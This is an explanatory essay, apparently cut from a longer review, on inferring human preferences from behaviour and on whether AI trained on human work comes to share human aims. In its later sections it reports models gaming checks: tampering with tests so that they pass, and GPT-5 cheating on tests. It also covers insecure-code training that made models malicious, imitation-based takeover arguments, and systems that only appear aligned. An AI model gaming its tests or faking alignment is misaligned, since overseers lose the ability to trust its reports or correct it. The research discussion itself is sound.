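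Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are short. They argue, but don't prove, that the natural one is longer because it has to put exact numbers on biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. A very different programming language could make the natural explanation the shortest, but choosing that language would require already knowing the explanation. Even if the natural explanation were short, its opposite would be short too.

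### When the learner has the wrong idea of the person

In practice, researchers avoid these degenerate explanations by assuming a planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to infer preferences. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward, and both have arrived at the same formula for the probability of each choice.

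The same formula can describe either mistakes or changing preferences, however. The guest in the earlier example takes tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and dishwater 10%. If the guest is Boltzmann-rational, they always like tea best but sometimes choose badly. In the economists' version, the guest makes no mistakes, but their preferences shift with something the observer can't see, such as mood. Both versions predict the same percentages. A host who believes the guest makes mistakes should always serve tea, while a host who believes the guest's preferences change should let them choose, because tea would be the wrong drink 40% of the time. So the ambiguity affects plausible models of people as well as implausible ones.

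Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe other cases in which a learner with a wrong model of a person infers the wrong goal, because it mistakes a lack of information for a preference. If a man walks to a café and finds it closed, a learner that assumes he knew the opening hours will conclude that he wanted a walk. When another person keeps forgetting passwords, the learner infers that the person wants to reset them.

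They also calculated what a learner would infer from procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. If she were fully rational, she would do it on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumed rational choice with some random noise was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it on the ninth day, this learner attributed her behavior to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A learner that allowed for people giving too much weight to the present never became confident that she didn't care about the task.

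Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that knows about the goal could predict all 100, but if it misjudges the timing by a couple of days, it will score lower than the first learner. The two explanations lead to obviously different predictions only if a shortcut appears, because someone who enjoys the work would ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans add that most available data consists of short glimpses of many people, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one. Collections of finished work have a similar limitation.

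A theory that accurately predicts a person's behaviour in every situation may still be wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, but people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it. Some writers suggest relying on choices that people make after reflection, such as thinking for a long time or asking experts. People plausibly make fewer mistakes in those conditions, but turning that assumption into a safe and practical algorithm is still difficult.

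### How much damage a small error can do

No model of human choice will be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model may not lead to a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), and most pairs are about 0.5 apart.

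If the learner's assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, or if the learner is slightly wrong about the dynamics, its error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. In the worst case, the inferred reward may be no closer to the true one than an arbitrary reward would typically be. Published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary considerably, so the learner is unlikely to assume exactly the right discount factor.

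Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a guest is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and values tea 0.01 more than coffee. Offered only those two, the guest takes tea 50.25% of the time. If the learner's records show 49.75%, it will infer that the guest prefers coffee. This mistake hardly matters, because the guest barely cares. But a reward can also contain large amounts that cancel out in the current environment, like the points for entering and leaving the park on the way to the station. Ruling out small rewards therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the large amounts may stop cancelling when conditions change.

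These theorems, too, concern only the worst case. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports more encouraging experiments, which used many models of bias from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, the experiments confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank when the model improved.

A known bias can even make a person's goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* gives an example in which a person can go for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

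### Assumptions that people share

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include beliefs about what counts as reasonable behaviour. Their theorem therefore means that a learner needs some of the same assumptions before it can use the evidence as people do, not that human intent is unknowable.

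De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that we can infer a lot about people's values from one such assumption, that people value many things for what they expect those things to bring about. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen them near one, because a scorpion threatens other things people value, such as health.

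The same idea can help to locate a mistake. Suppose that flu would cost Miriam 10 points and that she expects a vaccine to lower her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth

10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 points

to her. If she wrongly believes that it would raise her risk to 30%, it is worth −1 point and she will refuse it. A learner that keeps track of her beliefs separately from her goals can explain the refusal without concluding that she wants flu.

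This still assumes that Miriam acts sensibly on her beliefs, which her behaviour can't prove. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do once it has found a false belief. If someone smokes because they think it is harmless, the system has to choose between what they want now and what they would want if they knew more.

### Getting an error model from elsewhere

The process that led to a decision is one source of evidence about intent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but if her procedure is to estimate her chances from the cards and call when they are above 50%, that suggests she wants money. Source code can provide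 this kind of evidence, as long as its names mean what they appear to mean.

A learner could also study people's errors on tasks where it knows the goal, then apply what it learns to other tasks. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, but found significant practical difficulties. The approach also works only if people make similar mistakes in both sets of tasks. A programmer's errors with prices, for example, may be little help in predicting her errors with refunds.

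Asking for more demonstrations can make a person's errors easier to model. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks the demonstrator to pay attention to features that the first demonstrations neglected. Because the robot directed the person's attention, it can treat the new demonstrations as reliable about those features and less reliable about the others. It assumes that the person's goal has stayed the same. Standard methods would treat the first and new demonstrations as equally informative.

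A rough error model may be enough for narrow tasks. Christiano accepts that the usual assumptions can work for driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Rawat and Rust describe a project in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and safety, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Most drivers know where they are going and choose a fairly sensible route, so treating their deviations as noise does limited harm. An accounting system has many more purposes, and the people who built it may have misunderstood some of them.

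### Learning when nobody demonstrates the best behaviour

Recent work weakens the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several imperfect demonstrators and give each one a limit, εₖ, on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. The learner keeps a reward r only if every demonstrator k satisfies

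best possible score under r − demonstrator k's score under r ≤ εₖ

Adding a demonstrator can remove rewards from the set but never add any. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can come close to those that make the best behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator behaves nearly that well. This result requires that the demonstrators' behaviour vary enough that each badly wrong reward is exposed by at least one of them, and that the limits not exclude the true reward.

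One test of the method used a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. It measured how far the best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, with 0 being perfect. Going from one demonstrator to 20 lowered this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. For a standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations together, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

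In a second test, a language model learned from five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made incorrect calls to the others. With all five demonstrators, the new method ranked the best answer above a nearly correct one 75.2% of the time. The standard method averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The new method requires limits on how large people's mistakes can be, but not a description of what kind they make. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal those limits, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown. Suppose 5% of the shop's amounts are refunds with half a cent, and every programmer cuts off the fraction. If the purpose was to favour customers, each program falls short by 0.05 on a scale where a perfect one scores 1. A limit of 0.1 leaves both purposes in the set, but a limit of 0.01 removes the purpose of favouring customers,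 even if it was the real one.

A reward that scores everything equally also passes any limit. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy they assume is much worse. If that policy rounds at random, the method chooses the reward for cutting off fractions, because that is what all the programmers did. On the grid, each demonstrator knew a portal that the others didn't, so together they could make up for their individual mistakes. The programmers all made the same mistake, so the learner needs someone else to tell it what the refund should have been.

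## Would an AI trained on human products share human aims?

A language model is trained on far more than one shop's programs. The text also includes customers' complaints about refunds, accounting manuals and arguments about fairness, which may provide the outside opinion that the shop's own code lacks. Some researchers therefore hope that a model trained on enough human work will end up with roughly the same aims as people.

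For an AI trained on human products to share human aims, the model has to contain a usable concept of what people want, somebody or something has to pick that concept out from all the others, and the finished system has to act on it. A model could have the concept without anyone being able to find it, and even if developers found it, the system could act on something else.

### The written record as evidence

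Stuart Russell, who wrote an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, thinks machines should learn people's preferences from evidence instead of being given a fixed goal. His *If We Succeed* (2022) counts almost anything people do as evidence, including choices, inaction, commands, artifacts and social structures. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he also wants machines to use written records, because what some people say may be mistaken or malicious.

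In the slides for another talk, Russell mentions vast amounts of evidence about human behaviour and about people's attitudes to that behaviour. A collection of programs alone contains little evidence of those attitudes. In *If We Succeed*, a machine watches a chess player make a losing move, assumes that the player is perfectly rational, and concludes that the player wanted to lose. If the machine had also read a few chess books, it would have evidence that players call such moves blunders.

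Text can supply part of the error model that a learner needs to separate people's aims from their mistakes. *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* makes this argument about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had some ability to judge from a story what a person was trying to do. It had evidently picked up some of the shared assumptions about reasonable behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann proved a learner needs. But the method works only on descriptions, and a description may already imply whether an action was a mistake. For example, "she forgot about refunds" and "she ignored refunds" could describe the same programmer, but only the first implies that she made a mistake.

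The record also contains a lot of pretence. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, doubts people who say kale salad is their favourite food, since they may be saying it to impress others. People also leave out most of what they want. Someone who asks an AI system for a way to make a new material doesn't want the system to cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process, but would hardly think to mention it.

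### Alignment by default

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues the aims that people intend. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how this might happen without special effort. The argument starts with a perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere. But as with Christiano's complete table of a person's behaviour, nobody would know how to find them.

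The same is true of trees, since a molecular simulation of a forest has no part that stands for "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict have simple, identifiable signals for trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest.

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) gives the example of gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, and soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for prediction. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligent machine. A network with limited computing power also has to summarise, so it should arrive at many of the same concepts as people.

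Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values. According to a later comment under the essay, nearly everyone missed the distinction between those values and the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Wentworth was confident that the things are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values are, since they vary more between cultures. Wentworth later raised the estimate for this narrower claim to at least 85%.

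The next step is to train the system on data about what people want. Such data is always an imperfect proxy, but a system that already has the right concept could score well by using that concept. A reviewer of the essay compares this to a stranger who doesn't speak your language pointing at two power outlets in turn. You would assume the stranger meant power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from.

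A second reviewer puts the argument in terms of learning theory. Concepts learned from plentiful unlabelled data make the target shorter to describe, so the learner needs fewer labelled examples. Joshi and colleagues proved a bound on how many examples are enough. For example, if it takes 10,000 bits to specify the right reward from scratch, about 3.2 million examples are enough to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence. That number falls to about 7,700 if the reward takes only 20 bits to specify using concepts the model already has.

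Even if the concept is there, Wentworth gave this step only a 10–20% chance of producing an aligned system. That put the whole path's chance of success at about 10% in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term. The first reviewer thought 10% was much too high.

### What people want and what they approve

When a system is trained on human feedback, the labels come from people, whose judgements have patterns of their own. Jones (2026) points out in a lecture on AI that such a system learns a statistical approximation of what people appear to prefer, rather than learning values directly.

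Suppose the shop trains a model on reviewers' verdicts on thousands of refunds. The reviewers have a blind spot, so in 3% of cases they systematically approve what customers don't want. The model already has a concept of what customers want, and describing the blind spot as well would take another 40 bits. There are also about a million unrelated concepts, each of which disagrees with the verdicts half the time. If the learner halves a concept's probability for every extra bit, and reviewers also press the wrong button at random, it needs roughly this many verdicts:

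| Random errors | To find "what customers want" | To switch to "what reviewers approve" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 530 |
| 40% | 340 | 11,400 |

Between the two numbers, the learner uses the concept the shop would want. Wentworth hoped for a range like this, in which the data is good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how people produced it. Noise helps in the example at 1,000 verdicts, because only the learner with cleaner data has switched. But noise delays both discoveries by the same factor, and the range is wide because the blind spot is rare and complicated. With enough data, the learner switches however noisy the verdicts are. Wentworth warned that the range might not exist, and expected most real training objectives to be so poor that a little data would reveal their flaws.

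Wentworth debated the same problem in a 2020 forum exchange about GPT-3. The other participant thought that pointing a model at human values was ordinary programming by example, like teaching a network that knows other animals to recognise koalas. Wentworth replied that a "koala" label comes from a physical process, such as a person looking at a photograph. With enough computing power, a learner can predict the labels better by modelling that process, errors included, than by using the concept of a koala. The other participant suggested asking people about the cases where the two methods give different labels. That works for koalas, but people may judge such cases wrongly when they involve a complicated program or a long-term plan.

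They also disagreed about programs. Many projects on GitHub have a README, a file that describes what the program does. The other participant thought that a collection of READMEs paired with their programs comes close to defining "do what I mean". Wentworth compared relying on this to handing a programmer a description and accepting whatever comes back, which in developers' experience generally works very badly. The other participant replied that this is because programmers are expensive. If a machine can write the program for almost nothing, the user can try it, correct the description and run the machine again.

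Coding agents have since made this way of working practical, which supports the reply. But an agent working this way learns much of what the user meant from the user's corrections. The old programs give it the skill to carry out those corrections.

### Could the concept be missing altogether?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would even have the right concept. In the discussion under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he expects an AI to think about things like electrons in a way we would recognise, but not about matters that depend on the thinker's own make-up. For example, people find something easy to understand if it takes them little effort, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. Yudkowsky thinks human values depend largely on the thinker's make-up. Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI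 concepts will be alien to ours, and thought that nearly every technical approach to alignment would fail in that case.

Another participant replied that anything that predicts people has to keep track of such concepts, because people act on them. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem makes it easier to predict students' wrong answers. Similarly, a model that predicts complaints about the shop's refunds needs some representation of what the customers expected to get.

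This argument works well for models trained on human text, since so much of what people write depends on what somebody wanted. It gives less reason to think the concept would still be accurate in situations nobody has written about. The first reviewer of *Alignment By Default* also doubted that the ordinary concept would be good enough. People use the phrase "human values" in contradictory ways, and an AI that pursued the version in an average YouTube video might mostly produce displays of virtue.

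### Knowing an aim and having it

The participant who compared people to students saw little reason to expect an AI's own aims to resemble the human values it represents. An AI could understand an aim without sharing it, just as a burglar knows what a lock is for, and could even use that knowledge to work against the aim.

Russell worries instead that a system might acquire human aims in the wrong way. In a 2023 talk transcribed by the blog New Savanna (2023), he calls some goals indexical, meaning that they depend on who has them. If Russell likes coffee in the morning, a robot that has learned this should make him a cup, not drink one itself. Wanting to rule the universe is also indexical, and a machine that copied that goal would become more dangerous as it became more capable.

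*AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024) argues that because people pursue goals, a language model that learns to imitate them is likely to develop something similar internally, and would then pursue those goals as its own. As evidence, Russell cites chatbots that have tried to persuade users to marry them, a goal that is normal for a person but deviant for a machine.

The example doesn't show that the chatbot had a goal. It may have been continuing the kind of conversation in which people declare their love, and it may have dropped the subject as soon as the user did. Better evidence would be a system that kept working toward the same goal across different tasks, even when nothing in the text suggested it.

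Russell proposes instead that we build machines whose only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, and which account for their uncertainty about what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. It would use the written record as evidence about what people want, not as a pattern for its own behaviour. It would not contain one universal set of values, an idea Russell rejects in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*.

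Wentworth also trusts ordinary training less in later work. In the 2024 discussion with Yudkowsky, Wentworth did not expect it to reliably give an AI any aim its developers chose. *The Plan* proposes instead learning to read an AI's internal concepts, finding one that would make a good target, and redirecting the system's search for solutions toward it. Someone would choose that concept deliberately, whereas in 2020 Wentworth hoped that training would happen to select it.

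Researchers can't yet do this. Wentworth says that how networks represent the structure of the world is a wide open question. A critic of the plan thinks the target is also a problem, because "love" and "humour" may be natural concepts for people but not for AIs. The critic adds that people's values change as they learn and reflect, in ways that depend on how human minds work, so an AI with today's values might not develop them as people would.

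### Is close imitation safe?

A system with no concern for people might still be safe if it behaves the way people do. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be easy to distinguish from a person, but it is trained to be as hard to distinguish from one as possible.

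They then rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour. One argument that doesn't, which they take from the AI researcher David Krueger, goes as follows:

- "Do this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would".
- Some of the human actions in the training data will look like the best possible ones, so the imitator may learn the simpler idea.
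- In similar situations, it will then do the task as well as possible instead of as a human would.
- The best way to make sure of almost anything is to take control of humanity and use all its resources.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain all its data. A model on which people act like people in most situations, but like perfect planners in a few special ones, is more complicated than a model on which they always act like people. They also object that the argument relies on two different ideas of competence. People sometimes agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure that a paper turned out well, so nothing in the data looks like that kind of planning.

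The reply convincingly answers Krueger's argument, but other dangers remain. Cohen and Hutter discuss only total control and extinction, but a faithful imitation of a fraudster would still commit fraud. They also assume that the imitation is good. An imitator can go wrong when its own actions take it into situations that the demonstrator never met, and an AI system can run as thousands of copies at once, which no human has done. An imitator can also exceed its teachers, as the chess model did when it always played its most probable move. But it could do so only by combining moves that people had already made, which is far from the planning that Krueger has in mind.

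Cohen and Hutter's answer to Krueger is also relevant to Russell's worry. If a good imitator had acquired a human wish for power, it would pursue power about as competently as a human does. The wish becomes much more dangerous if developers then make the system more capable than people.

### Adding rewards

Developers want systems that are better than people, so after imitation training they add rewards, for example for passing tests or giving answers that people prefer. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance applies only to imitators, which they contrast with long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. *Foom & Doom 2* similarly argues that training on text is safer than reinforcement learning, and that future AIs will be unlike today's language models.

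A small amount of reward training can make a rare human habit common. Suppose a model that closely imitates human programmers makes 1,000 attempts at a very hard programming task. It fails honestly 990 times, solves the task once, and tampers with the tests to make them pass nine times, as a few desperate programmers might. If developers keep only the attempts that pass and train the model on those, tampering goes from under 1% of its attempts to nine out of ten of its new training examples. A person might have produced any one of these examples, but tampering is far more common among them than it is among people.

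Researchers disagree about how such training affects a system's aims. One fear is that it produces a mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards, and that these would lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes this fear seriously but is less worried than Yudkowsky, especially about AIs of intermediate capability.

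### Evidence from recent models

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models often recognised that something was wrong and did it anyway. The coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually find the flaws in their own insecure code, and GPT-5 cheated far less on contradictory tests when it could hand the task back to a human. A model that hadn't understood the request would have had no reason to hand it back so often.

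This supports the claim that models have a usable concept of what a user wants, at least for a well-specified program, but it also suggests that they won't necessarily act on it. The concept may also be much weaker where intent is less explicit, since models shown faulty code often mistook what it did for what it was supposed to do.

Anthropic's experiments give some support to Wentworth's idea that a few examples can pick out a broad concept. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on a fairly small set of examples in which an assistant advises users about ethical dilemmas made it behave much better when it was tempted itself, so something it learned from the advice must have carried over to its own conduct. A general concept of good behaviour would explain this, but greater caution would also explain part of it.

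In the insecure-code experiments, training models on flawed programs made them malicious in unrelated conversations. This suggests that examples can also point a model at a bad concept. Developers may therefore need only a few examples to teach a model a broad concept, but it may not be the one they intended.

It is hard to tell which stage of training caused these results. Today's leading models are trained with rewards as well as imitation, so either could be responsible for a failure. The 2021 version of Codex is a clearer case, because it had no reward training and buggy examples still made its code worse.

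GPT-5's trick of creating an object that equals every string looks more like a product of reward training than of imitation. But people also write code just to satisfy tests, so the model could have picked up the idea from human code and then made a habit of it because it was rewarded. Testing the same model before and after reward training would help to separate the effects of imitation and reward.

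Some researchers have become much more hopeful. *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) points out that Claude Opus 3, when asked seriously, accepts being shut down if this leads to better outcomes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because current strategies seemed good enough that more speculative work was pointless. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. Transformer itself maintains that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

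A model's answer about being shut down is weak evidence of its aims, because a model that had only learned what a well-meaning AI would say could give the same answer. Its behaviour when it has something to gain is better evidence, provided it doesn't recognise the situation as a test. Wentworth expected developers to try many training methods and keep the systems that seemed to do what people wanted. This would also keep systems that only appeared to do so, which Wentworth considered the most likely way for alignment by default to fail.
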